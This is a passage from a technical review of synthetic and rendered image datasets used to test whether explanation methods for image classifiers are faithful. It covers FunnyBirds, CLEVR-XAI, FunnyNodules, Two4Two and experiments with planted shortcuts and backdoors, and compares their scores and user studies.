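The mechanism of a hand-built network is known, but only simple networks can be designed this way. Another remedy is to keep the trained network and check that it behaves as the reference assumes. FunnyBirds does this when it leaves misclassified images out of the synthetic data check and filters images for target sensitivity. The scores then describe only the images that passed. Correct classification also shows only that the network used some sufficient set of parts, not which one. In the ten-class dataset by Pahde and colleagues, a single part defines each class, so correct classification is much more informative about which part the network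 used. However, the network no longer has to combine evidence from several parts.

Measuring the trained network's response to part removal needs no assumption about what it learned. It does require altered images that the network can handle, which rendering and training on incomplete birds provide, and a convention for dividing the credit. Removing parts in pairs would show how much that convention matters. For the beak and tail, one can calculate

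v(all parts) − v(all but the beak) − v(all but the tail) + v(all but both)

The result is 0 if the logit is the sum of the two signals, −3 if the logit is the larger signal, and 3 if the logit is the smaller one. Five parts form ten pairs, so measuring every pair would take only ten more images per bird. None of the FunnyBirds protocols includes this measurement.

Testing only pairs of parts could miss some of the redundancy. If any one of three parts is enough, removing two of them changes nothing, so the measured interaction is 0, as it would be if the parts were independent. Testing all 32 combinations would also reveal this kind of redundancy. If the network's logits were nearly additive, single deletion and Shapley values would give almost the same importances, and it would be much harder to blame a low correctness score on the choice of reference.

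## Other generated image sets for testing explanations

FunnyBirds takes most of its reference answers from the trained network, but most other generated image sets take theirs from the rule that assigns the labels. This is simpler but assumes the network follows the rule. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) ask a network questions about rendered solids. *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) introduces PseudoKitchens, a set of photorealistic kitchen scenes, and *PUG* (2023) describes scenes made with a video-game engine. Two other papers use images made without 3D. *FunnyNodules* (Gallée, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses drawings of abstract lung nodules, and *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) uses geometric shapes pasted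 onto crowded pictures. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues reduce the FunnyBirds images to silhouettes and extend part removal to other kinds of data.

| Image set | What the designer controls | Reference answer | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunnyBirds | Body parts, background objects, camera, light | Mostly the trained model's response to removing parts | Cartoon, 3D |
| CLEVR-XAI | Solids, their properties and positions, the question | Objects the question refers to (labeling rule) | Simple solids with realistic light and shadow, 3D |
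| PseudoKitchens | Ingredients, kitchen, textures, camera, light | Recipe definitions and ingredient masks (labeling rule) | Photorealistic, 3D |
| PUG: Animals | Animal, background, size, texture, camera | Recorded scene settings, no heat-map reference | Near-photorealistic, 3D |
| FunnyNodules | Six visual properties and the class rule | Class rule and a region for each property (labeling rule) | Abstract grey shapes, 2D |
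| Shapes on busy backgrounds | Shape, color, size, rotation, position | Pixels of the shape (labeling rule) | Flat shapes on detailed drawings, 2D |
| Bird silhouettes | Body parts | The trained model's response to removing parts | Black and white, 2D |

Researchers use other rendered sets, such as CLEVR-Hans, Two4Two and 3D Shapes, mainly for experiments with planted shortcuts.

### Questions that pick out an object

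CLEVR, the older dataset behind CLEVR-XAI, tests visual question answering: a network receives an image and a question and chooses one of 28 answers. Each scene shows 3 to 10 cubes, spheres and cylinders on a grey surface, in two sizes, two materials and eight colors. For CLEVR-XAI, Arras, Osman and Samek rendered 10,000 new scenes and generated 39,761 simple questions about them, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" Only one object matters for each of these questions, and its pixels are the reference for judging explanations. To get the objects' exact outlines, they rendered each scene a second time with the lights off and a flat color for each object.

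The main score, mass accuracy, is the share of a heat map's total that falls on the right object:

Mass accuracy = (sum of the scores inside the mask) / (sum of all scores)

A map that spread its scores evenly would get only the object's share of the image, which is about 6% for an object of 1,000 pixels in the 128 × 128 images the network used. Rank accuracy is the share of the K highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the mask, where K is the number of pixels in the mask.

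The network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, and Arras and colleagues scored ten explanation methods on those answers, six of which are shown in the table. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the logit back through the network, dividing it at each layer among the neurons that contributed to it.

| Method | Mass on the right object | Mass on any object | Rank accuracy | Rank accuracy, objects over 1,000 pixels |
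|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.55 |

These are best-case scores, like the completeness scores on FunnyBirds, because Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings based on its results on the benchmark. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 with the average image color as the baseline, but only 0.27 with the usual black baseline.

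Integrated Gradients put 97% of its total on objects but only 71% on the right one. The quarter that fell on other objects may be an error, or it may be accurate, since a network looking for the tiny cyan sphere might check the other spheres to rule them out. Arras and colleagues tested their assumption on questions about color, which can be answered only from the object itself, and the scores barely changed. But the network has to find the right object for those questions too, so the test doesn't exclude the possibility that it checks other objects.

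Guided Backpropagation does surprisingly well, given that its maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized a network's weights. About four-fifths of the importance it assigned to objects went to the right one. An edge detector would have marked all the objects, so these maps must partly reflect how the network processes the question.

Another 100,000 questions involve comparisons, counting and positions, and for these nobody can say exactly which objects are relevant. Arras and colleagues therefore made several masks for each question. Integrated Gradients scored 0.67 on the narrowest mask and 0.87 on the widest question-dependent one, while LRP scored 0.82 and 0.91. The ranking of the methods stayed largely the same across masks. The scores exclude counting questions, which the network answered less reliably, and questions whose answer is that no such object exists, because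 there is nothing to mark.

### Photorealistic scenes

PseudoKitchens has ten recipes and five kitchens assembled in Blender. The network has to identify the recipe from the ingredients on the counters and tables. A program picks the recipe, kitchen, surface textures, lighting and camera position at random, and adds irrelevant objects such as saucepans. It saves an exact mask of every ingredient and a file with everything needed to render the scene again, so a researcher could remove one ingredient and leave the rest unchanged.

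Hill and colleagues made the set for models that explain their predictions through concepts, and their experiments don't use the masks. The researchers start with a model that has learned coarse concepts such as "contains fruit" and search its internal activations for finer ones such as "contains apples". A new model trained on the discovered concepts recognized them with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.75 for the same design without them. Correcting the new model's mistakes about the finer concepts tended to improve its recipe predictions, which is evidence that the predictions depend on those concepts.

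Scoring heat maps with the masks would be difficult because part of the evidence for a recipe can be a missing ingredient, which has no location to mark. Hot chocolate takes chocolate and milk, and chocolate fudge cake takes both of these and five other ingredients, so the absence of eggs and flour is part of the evidence for hot chocolate. Removing ingredients can also turn one recipe into another, since a smoothie without its milk and yogurt is a valid fruit salad. FunnyBirds avoids this by giving every species all five parts. Some ingredients are also hidden or out of the frame, which may be one reason even an ordinary network classified only 67% of the recipes correctly.

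Researchers at Meta and in Montreal used the Unreal Engine to make *PUG* (Photorealistic Unreal Graphics). One of its four sets, PUG: Animals, has 215,040 images, one for every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 textures and 4 camera orientations. If a network recognizes an elephant on a road but not the same elephant in a museum, the background must be the cause. In one experiment, a ResNet-50 trained on images with 50 of the backgrounds classified more than 99% of them correctly, but only 80% of the images with the other 14.

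Comparisons like this describe the trained model, so explanations could be checked against them. A faithful explanation should attribute the elephant error partly to the museum. However, *PUG* presents its sets as tests of robustness, learned representations and models that combine images with text. No factor in PUG: Animals removes part of an animal, so a comparison with FunnyBirds part scores would need new scenes.

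### Properties instead of parts

Doctors judge lung nodules partly by properties such as roundness, which can't be deleted from an image, so FunnyNodules changes them instead. Its program draws a grey ellipse and sets its roundness, spikiness, edge sharpness, size and brightness on scales from 1 to 5. A sixth property, an internal texture, is either present or absent. A fixed rule turns the six values into a class from 1 to 5.

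The effect of roundness depends on the texture. Without the texture, an oval nodule adds 2 to the score that determines the class, and a round one subtracts 2. With the texture, an oval nodule subtracts 2 and a round one adds 2.

Gallée and colleagues trained five networks and redrew the same nodules with only one property changed. The effect of property *a* is

Δ(a) = average of [f(x with *a* at its maximum) − f(x with *a* at its minimum)]

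where f is the predicted class. For HierViT, a vision transformer that explains itself with prototypes, making the nodules as spiky as possible raised the prediction by 1.63 on average. The labeling rule gives 1.4, so the network reacted slightly too strongly. On roundness, the networks followed the rule only for nodules without the internal texture.

The accuracy figures can easily hide such a mistake, because an answer counts as correct if it is within one class of the truth. With 1,800 training images, all five networks scored at least 0.95. If the classes were equally common, always answering 3 would score 0.6.

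Gallée and colleagues also propose a Trust Index,

TI = P − A/P

where P is the accuracy on the class and A the average accuracy on the properties. A positive value is supposed to warn that a network gets the class right without having learned the properties. The index has a flaw, though. It is zero when A equals P², so a network with an accuracy of 0.8 on both gets −0.2. Trained on 100 images, ResNet-50 had an index of −0.225 with P at 0.828, and equal accuracies would already have given −0.172. The concept bottleneck model, at −1.341, had a real imbalance. Its P was 0.478, and the formula puts A at about 0.87, so it had learned the properties but not how to combine them.

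Each property also has its own mask, such as a ring along the border for edge sharpness. HierViT's heat maps followed the general outline of the nodule and matched the masks poorly, although Gallée and colleagues compared them only by eye. Its prototypes did much better, showing the right value of a property in 88% to 100% of cases, again mostly with a tolerance of one step. Roundness, spikes and edge sharpness all appear at the border, so a heat map is a poor way to tell them apart. Gallée and colleagues don't claim the shapes are medically valid, and they warn that results on them don't transfer directly to real nodules.

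### Part removal in other kinds of data

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues adapt part removal to binary images, time series and tables. For binary images, they merge each bird's part map into a white silhouette on a black background. This leaves 47 of the 50 classes, because some species differ only in color.

For time series, they trace the silhouette's outline and record each point's distance from the center, which gives up to 1,251 values. They then remove a part from the image and trace the outline again, measuring from the original center so that the distances stay comparable. However, removing a wing also changes the outline's length and can shift every later value.

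The tables have three columns with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The label depends on whether a weighted sum of sines of the three values exceeds 0.6. A column can't be removed, so its value is lowered by one step instead, and the change in output is recorded.

The tests covered nine explanation methods, counting two variants of T-SHAP, a method for time series. In the next table, the similarity score is 1 if an explanation distributes importance exactly as the reference does. The figure after the slash is an AUC, which measures whether important places score higher than randomly chosen ones, where 0.5 is chance level. The AUC doesn't apply to tabular data.

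| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 / 0.51 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 / 0.56 | – | 0.636 |
| Gradient | 0.378 / 0.50 | – | 0.980 |
| RISE | 0.343 / 0.57 | 0.522 / 0.71 | – |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 / 0.85 | 0.007 / 0.50 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 / 0.93 | 0.442 / 0.65 | 0.560 |
| T-SHAP, window variant | – | 0.424 / 0.49 | – |
| T-SHAP, region variant | – | 0.386 / 0.49 | – |
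| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |

On silhouettes, LIME ranks last by similarity but first by AUC. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out that LIME and KernelSHAP first divide the image into patches, which separates the bird from the black background. Both methods locate the bird but don't give its parts the right importance. The differences in similarity are small relative to the spread of the scores, which for Integrated Gradients have a mean of 0.38 and a standard deviation of 0.43.

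The gradient's near-perfect result on tabular data is almost guaranteed, because measuring the change in output after a step of 0.01 is nearly the same as calculating the gradient. LORE and Integrated Gradients are designed to explain somewhat different things, so their lower scores are weak evidence about their quality.

KernelSHAP probably did so poorly on time series because of its settings. It treated every time step as a separate feature and used only a small set of reference examples to save computing time. On silhouettes, it used 25 samples per explanation, while LIME used 1,500.

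Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that no method is consistently faithful and that different kinds of data call for different methods. They cite a "no free lunch" theorem for explanations, which holds that no method can be best everywhere. Their results support the first conclusion better than the second, because the reference and the settings changed along with the data, and only LIME and KernelSHAP ran on all three kinds.

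### Shapes pasted onto pictures

The easiest design to produce needs no 3D models. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues place circles, squares and triangles, each either filled or empty, on backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Color, size, rotation and position are random. All six classes draw on the same backgrounds, so the networks can't use the background to predict the class, and the test pictures use backgrounds that are new to the networks. The networks reached about 99% accuracy.

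The score is the cosine similarity between the heat map and a reference mask of the pixels that belong to the shape, which rewards filling in the shape. If a map marks a fraction p of the shape evenly and nothing else, its score is √p. Marking only a quarter of a triangle, for example around its corners, therefore gives 0.5, even if the network uses only the corners. A map that evenly marks the whole triangle plus three times its area in background also gets 0.5. Empty shapes are also difficult to score, because the evidence that a circle is empty includes the background visible inside it.

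Domeniconi and colleagues use the set to test the metrics that researchers apply to photographs, where there is no reference. One of these, Average Drop, keeps only the highlighted regions visible and measures how far the class probability falls. A map that highlights everything gets a perfect score. Their own metric, ARCC, is the harmonic mean of three numbers: the ROAD score, the map's stability when the method is run again on the masked image, and a term that rewards small highlighted areas. ARCC followed the cosine similarity more closely than the other metrics they compared. The small shapes may have helped, since ARCC favors small highlighted areas.

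### What 3D rendering adds

A program can remove a pasted shape without rendering the image again, because it still has the picture underneath. Rendering is useful when one part of an object lies in front of another. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues remove a part from a silhouette by turning its pixels black. Doing this to a bird's eye would leave a hole in the head behind it. Rendering the bird again without the eye avoids this.

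Overlapping objects also make the task more like ordinary vision. Arras and colleagues argue that if objects never overlapped, a network could recognize them partly by the empty space around them. Domeniconi and colleagues list occlusion among the features they want to add to their shapes. Viewpoint is even harder to imitate in 2D, because a program can rotate and resize a flat drawing of a bird but can't show the bird from behind.

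Shadows make the images more realistic, but they also make it less certain which pixels a correct explanation should mark. The CLEVR-XAI masks exclude shadows, although Arras and colleagues acknowledge that a network could use a shadow to judge an object's shape. A faithful heat map that marked the shadow would then score lower. FunnyBirds probably has a milder form of this problem. Rendering a bird without its tail also removes the tail's shadow, so the drop in the logit reflects the loss of both, while the part map covers only the tail.

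Making these image sets takes computing time and modeling work. PseudoKitchens takes about 10 seconds per image on an RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card, or 33 hours for its 12,000 images. At that speed, a training set as large as that of FunnyBirds would take almost six days. *PUG* needs about one second per image on an older data-center card, and the work was spread over 64 of them. Some of its 3D models also had to be bought. The number of models limits the variety of the images, and PseudoKitchens has only five kitchens, so a network could learn to recognize each one.

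More realistic images may not change which explanation methods score well. Hesse and colleagues found that added realism made little difference to the FunnyBirds measurements, but they tested this only with their own birds.

### Whether the sets agree

Few methods appear in more than one comparison. The scores are on different scales, so only the order of the methods is informative. The FunnyBirds column gives the range of the mean explainability score across the three standard networks.

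| Method | FunnyBirds | CLEVR-XAI, mass accuracy | Silhouettes, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.81–0.85 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.66–0.86 | 0.09 | – |
| RISE | 0.62–0.78 | – | 0.34 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.57–0.69 | 0.43 | – |

Integrated Gradients beats Input×Gradient on both FunnyBirds and CLEVR-XAI, and it beats RISE on FunnyBirds and, narrowly, on silhouettes. Even this much agreement between the benchmarks depends on the settings, since Integrated Gradients would have scored below Input×Gradient on CLEVR-XAI with a black baseline. LIME's results are also compatible, as it separates the bird from the background well on silhouettes and its completeness on FunnyBirds is similar to that of Integrated Gradients.

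The results differ most clearly for Grad-CAM, which beat Input×Gradient on all three FunnyBirds networks but came last on CLEVR-XAI. Much of the difference is probably due to Grad-CAM's coarse maps. FunnyBirds adds up the scores within each body part, so some blur has little effect, while on CLEVR-XAI everything that spills over the edge of a small object lowers the result. On objects larger than 1,000 pixels, Grad-CAM's rank accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55, level with the plain gradient. The networks and tasks also differ, so object size may not be the whole explanation.

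CLEVR-XAI's results also conflict with those of tests on photographs. Hooker and colleagues found Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation no better than a random ranking after retraining, yet both are among the top methods on CLEVR-XAI. Arras and colleagues attribute the conflict to the older tests altering the images or the network. CLEVR-XAI alters neither, but it measures agreement with the question's logic, and a method can score well on this without being faithful to the network.

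Domeniconi and colleagues provide the most direct comparison available, having run the same ten methods on both their shapes and FunnyBirds with the same four network designs. They report how well each metric tracked the reference scores, but not how the methods ranked. Average Drop did worst on both sets. ARCC did best on the shapes, but was statistically tied with ROAD on FunnyBirds. The results from the two sets therefore broadly agree about which metrics to distrust. The runs have also already produced the ten methods' scores on each set, which would show whether the results agree about the methods too.

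## Planting a shortcut and looking for it

Most of the image sets described so far exclude misleading cues, so that a network has to use the evidence the task is about. Researchers who study shortcuts add one on purpose. They then know what the network may have learned by mistake and can check whether an explanation method reveals it.

### The recipe

The experimenter adds an artifact, such as a colored box, to a chosen share of one class's training images and trains a network as usual. At test time, the experimenter breaks the link between the artifact and the class by removing the artifact from that class's images or adding it to images of other classes, then measures how much accuracy the network loses.

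The share of images with the artifact matters less than how well the artifact predicts the label. Suppose the artifact appears in half the images of one class out of ten and nowhere else. A network that used only the artifact would be right 15% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. In a two-class task where the color of the wall matches the label in 95% of the images, a network that used only the wall color would be right 95% of the time.

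A large artifact can cover the real evidence and lower accuracy even if the network has learned no shortcut. Position is more complicated in a rendered scene than in an edited photograph. A tag pasted into the corner of an X-ray always occupies the same pixels, but a box in a fixed place beside a rendered bird moves around the picture as the camera moves.

The artifact may also be hard to separate from the object. A heat map can mark a box beside a bird without marking the bird, because the box has its own pixels. But an animal's color and shape share the same pixels, so a heat map that marks the animal doesn't show whether the model used color or shape.

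The last choice is whether to change the labels. In an ordinary planted shortcut, the labels stay correct and the artifact is only correlated with one class. In a backdoor, the experimenter also relabels the images that contain the artifact, so that the artifact overrides the real evidence.

### Two sets of birds with planted cues

In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) used the FunnyBirds generator to make one dataset of each kind for testing methods that remove a shortcut.

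The backdoor set has two species with 5,000 images each. A green box stands beside the bird in 33% of the class 0 images, and those images are labeled class 1.

The shortcut set has ten species with 1,000 images each, all correctly labeled. Half of the class 0 images contain one to ten artifacts, chosen from ten background objects, each with a fixed position relative to the bird. Images of the other classes contain none of these artifacts. Every image has at least ten background objects, so a network can't recognize class 0 by counting them. Classes 0 to 3 differ only in the beak, which makes the artifacts useful to the network because they identify class 0 even when the beak is hard to see.

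### Planted but not necessarily used

In the backdoor set, a network that recognized every bird but ignored the box would get the 1,650 relabeled images wrong and match only 83.5% of the labels, so it has to use the box to do better. In the shortcut set, a network that recognized every bird could match all the labels without using the artifacts. The artifacts make a shortcut available, but training may or may not lead the network to use it.

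In tests on the backdoor set, ResNet-18 classified 98.8% of the clean birds correctly but only 12.1% of those with the box. VGG16 fell from 98.8% to 27.3% and EfficientNet-B0 from 99.4% to 6.1%. Bareeva and colleagues note that the box can hide much of the beak, but losing that evidence would at worst reduce a two-class network to guessing, with an accuracy of about 50%. Accuracy this far below chance means that the box pushes the answer toward class 1. The results for birds with the box seem to come from only 33 birds (12.1% is 4 out of 33), so the differences between the three networks are uncertain.

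The corresponding figures for the shortcut set, 97% to 100%, don't show whether the networks used the artifacts. All the test birds with artifacts belong to class 0, so a network could classify them correctly from either the bird or the artifacts. A better test would place the same objects next to birds of class 1 and count how many of those birds the network assigned to class 0. Bareeva and colleagues report that about 4% to 5% of the attribution from LRP, the backward-pass method tested on CLEVR-XAI, fell on the artifacts, compared with 23% to 37% on the green box. This suggests that the networks used the artifacts less than the box, but the evidence comes from an explanation method, so using it to test explanation methods would be circular.

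Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a direct measure, the spurious score. Write j for the class that the cue goes with and f̂(x) for the predicted class. Then

score = share of the images with f̂(x) ≠ j for which f̂(x with the cue added) = j

They count a network as relying on the cue if the score is above 0.85, and as normal if it is below 0.1 for every cue and class. Nearly all the clean birds in the backdoor set were classified correctly, so the error rate with the box approximates this score. That rate was about 0.94 for EfficientNet-B0, 0.88 for ResNet-18 and 0.73 for VGG16. VGG16 would fall between the two categories, even though it was trained on the same data as the other two.

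Changing one factor of a rendered scene at a time allows finer measurements. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) did this with Two4Two, which generates abstract animals built from eight blocks. A "Peeky" has one pair of legs moved inward, and a "Stretchy" has it moved outward. Both classes are equally likely within a narrow range of leg positions, and in that range the researchers made Stretchies redder and Peekies bluer. They also made the blocks rounder for clear Stretchies and more cubic for clear Peekies, but block shape adds no information when the legs are ambiguous. Background and posture are unrelated to the class.

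They trained a network to 96.7% accuracy, then changed one factor at a time. The last column gives R², the share of the variation in the logit change that a linear fit on the factor explains.

| Factor changed | Predictions that flipped | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 0.933 |
| Color | 7.1% | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.307 |
| Bending of the body | 3.6% | 0.000 |
| Background color | 2.6% | 0.006 |

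Block shape, which had a planted bias, and bending, which had none, produced similar numbers of flips but different R² values. Bending the animal occasionally changes a close decision, in no consistent direction, while rounder blocks tend to shift the output toward one class. The network had therefore learned to use block shape, although it could have relied on the legs alone.

### Evidence, contradiction and fragility

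Lei You (2026), in *DECAF*, takes this kind of paired comparison further by following the network's response as the two images gradually appear. Let x⁺ be an image and x⁻ the same scene with one factor changed, and let q be the network's score for a class. The final difference is

d = q(x⁺) − q(x⁻)

Both images start from the same uninformative state, which in the main tests on rendered scenes is random noise with the overall color statistics of the dataset. They emerge from it in matching steps, and at each step t the method records

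r(t) = q(x⁺(t)) − q(x⁻(t))

If the magnitude of d exceeds a small threshold, every response with the same sign as d counts as evidence and every response with the opposite sign counts as contradiction. Otherwise, the factor makes no real difference to the finished image, and any response along the way counts as fragility. The method averages each quantity over the steps and many pairs.

Suppose a network's score for "cube" is 0.9 with a red wall and 0.3 with a blue one, so d is 0.6. Over four equally weighted steps, the differences are −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. The evidence is (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.6)/4 = 0.325 and the contradiction is 0.1/4 = 0.025. They add up to the full average size of the response, 0.35.

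The shortcut test uses 3D Shapes, a set of 480,000 rendered scenes that covers every combination of six factors: the colors of the floor, wall and object, and the object's size, shape and orientation. Lei You trained networks to recognize the object's shape while the wall color agreed with the label at a rate of 0.95 or 0.99. With two network designs and two random seeds, this gave eight training runs, from which the test takes 52 saved checkpoints. The measure of reliance on the wall is the accuracy lost when the cue is reversed:

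V = accuracy with the wall agreeing at 0.95 − accuracy with the wall agreeing at 0.05

A network that used only the wall would score about 95% and then 5%, so V would be 0.90. V would be 0 for a network that used only the shape.

Across the checkpoints, V had a correlation of 0.936 (90% interval 0.885 to 0.961) with the evidence margin, which is the evidence for the wall minus the evidence for the shape. The interval accounts for the similarity between checkpoints from the same run. V changed during training in six of the eight runs, and the margin tended to rise and fall with it in all six. The other two runs trained small vision transformers at the higher rate. These models relied on the wall throughout, and their margins stayed high.

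A further test shows why the split can be useful. Lei You trained 30 networks on tasks in which changing the wall color preserved, removed or reversed the effect of the object's color on the label. Contradiction had a rank correlation of 0.961 with how often the labels swapped, compared with −0.036 for the total size of the response. In the same paper, training did not always produce the intended behavior. Some models trained on tabular data suppressed a feature's effect, although the data was built so that the effect would reverse.

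All these measurements require someone to name the factor first. The researcher compared walls because that was where they had planted the bias. A hospital that receives a finished network has no list of factors to test.

### Shortcuts that nobody has mentioned

Adebayo and colleagues asked whether explanations would help in that situation. They planted three cues in hand X-rays labeled by bone age, knee X-rays labeled by arthritis severity, and photographs of ten dog breeds. The cues were a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background, each given to one class. They compared networks that relied on a cue with normal ones.

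They scored heat maps with structural similarity (SSIM), which measures how alike two images look and equals 1 when they are identical. The next table shows how closely each method's map for an image with the tag resembled an ideal map that marks only the tag. A useful method would score high for networks that use the tag and low for networks that ignore it.

| Method | Hands, tag used | Hands, tag ignored | Dogs, tag used | Dogs, tag ignored |
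|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. On the dog photographs, all four methods marked the tag about as strongly whether or not the network used it, so a developer would have learned almost nothing from seeing it highlighted. The plain gradient marked the tag slightly more when the network didn't use it. Guided Backpropagation has the highest scores in every column. This fits its poor result in the 2018 weight-randomization test, because a method that depends little on the network will tend to mark a conspicuous tag anyway. For the blurred background, none of the maps closely resembled the ideal one, and scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35 across the three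 tasks.

Two other kinds of explanation also depended on knowing the cue. TCAV measures how a class's logit responds when the network's internal activations move along a concept activation vector. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied example images of them, but it missed the blur. It gave fewer false alarms than the heat maps. Its scores for ordinary concepts, such as the wrist, did not show that the network relied on something else. Influence functions, which rank the training images by their effect on a prediction, brought up images with the cue only when the test image had it too.

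Adebayo and colleagues also showed explanations of dog classifiers to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. The researchers told one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the medians.

| Explanation | Normal, not told | Normal, told | Shortcut, not told | Shortcut, told |
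|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the participants who used TCAV and knew about possible shortcuts rejected the faulty classifier. The uninformed groups that saw an explanation gave it a neutral median rating of 3, and the researchers conclude that none of the explanations worked for uninformed users. The medians are slightly more favorable than that conclusion, because uninformed users of SmoothGrad and TCAV rated the faulty classifier one point below the normal one. The question may also be a poor test of what people noticed, because in pilot studies for Two4Two, Sixt and colleagues found that people judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

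### Information that people can't see

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) disputes the heat-map measures. Cardozo and colleagues scored maps of pure noise, which contain no information about any network. These maps still scored 0.965 for resemblance to the ideal map, and noise maps for shortcut and normal networks had a similarity of 0.996. Adebayo and colleagues, by contrast, report a similarity near zero for two random images. The two groups probably scaled their maps differently, so an SSIM value means little without a baseline computed the same way.

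Their alternative replaces the human viewer with a second classifier, which receives only an explanation and predicts whether the explained network relied on a shortcut. The score is this classifier's accuracy, where 0.5 is chance level. For each cue (a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image), they trained 100 networks with the shortcut and 100 without, and reserved 30 of each for testing.

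On 3D Shapes, Integrated Gradients maps revealed the network's shortcut in 98.7% to 100% of cases. Accuracy was at least 98.4% even for images that lacked the cue and came from classes unrelated to it, where a person would see no obvious sign of the shortcut. On dSprites, a set of flat white shapes, overall accuracy was lower, between 72% and 83%. Concept-based explanations did worse than the maps on 3D Shapes, at 57% to 72%.

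So heat maps can contain information about a shortcut that people miss. But the second classifier learned from 140 networks whose status the researchers knew, all with the same planted cue. Researchers couldn't train such a classifier for a cue they didn't suspect. It may also have recognized some general effect of the altered training images instead of the networks' reliance on the cue.

### Showing people rendered animals

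The Two4Two dataset is designed for tests with human participants, who can learn its two animals in minutes and have no prior expectations about them. *Two4Two* (2021), an earlier workshop paper, tested a simple baseline instead of an explanation method, showing participants example images sorted by the network's output. Of 30 participants, 83% recognized that limb position mattered, but only 43% found a planted color bias and 47% a planted rotation bias.

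Sixt and colleagues compared two explanation methods with a similar baseline, a grid of 50 images. The first method generated counterfactuals using the network itself, which is invertible, so its internal features can be turned back into an image. Moving the features toward one class and inverting them produces a series of images in which the animal gradually changes. The second method found concepts automatically and highlighted where they appeared.

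They recruited 240 people, each of whom saw one type of explanation, and kept 192 after excluding those who had misunderstood the task or copied their answers. Participants judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Attribute (correct answer) | Image grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
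|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position (relevant) | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Color (relevant) | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Block shape (relevant) | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| Overall | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

Counterfactuals helped people find the color bias, but their overall advantage over the plain grid was not statistically significant. They also led more people to suspect the background. The series changed the background slightly, by 0.045, compared with 0.440 for the animal's color on the same scale. Of the 21 participants who mentioned noticing this background change, 12 concluded that the background mattered.

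The concept explanations misled people. More than 80% of those who saw them called the background relevant, and over half called the legs irrelevant. Many had expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently, but the highlights often covered the whole animal. The study left out heat maps because color and shape occupy the same pixels.

Many participants who missed the color bias reasoned that color couldn't matter because both kinds of animal came in both colors. They were looking for a rule without exceptions, but a shortcut is usually only a tendency. The questionnaire named color as a candidate, which made the task easier than finding an unknown shortcut, but people who saw only the grid still did little better than guessing about color.

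### Watching the real evidence fade

*Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tests for a shortcut indirectly, by measuring how much a network relies on real concepts. Given a concept in words, such as "smiling", the method uses a model trained on images and text to find pictures that show the concept and the patches where it appears. It then hides those patches and measures how far the probability of a class falls. If a network comes to rely on a shortcut, hiding real concepts should lower that probability less.

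They used CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday scenes. Into each class's training images they inserted a block of solid color, always in the same place and with one color per class. They trained a separate network at each of 11 rates, from 0% to 100%. For rate s, the accuracy gap is

Δ(s) = accuracy on clean images − accuracy on images with blocks at rate s

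The gap starts near zero and becomes more negative as the network relies more on the blocks. The researchers correlated this gap with the average size of the attributions to 26 facial concepts or 103 scene concepts. If a method's attributions to real concepts shrink as the network uses those concepts less, the correlation should be positive.

| Method | CelebA | COCO-Stuff |
|---|---|---|
| Hide and Seek | 0.85 | 0.82 |
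| TCAV | 0.27 | −0.42 |
| PCBM with ResNet-18 | −0.84 | −0.28 |
| PCBM with CLIP | 0.71 | −0.62 |
| PCBM with SigLIP | 0.66 | −0.63 |

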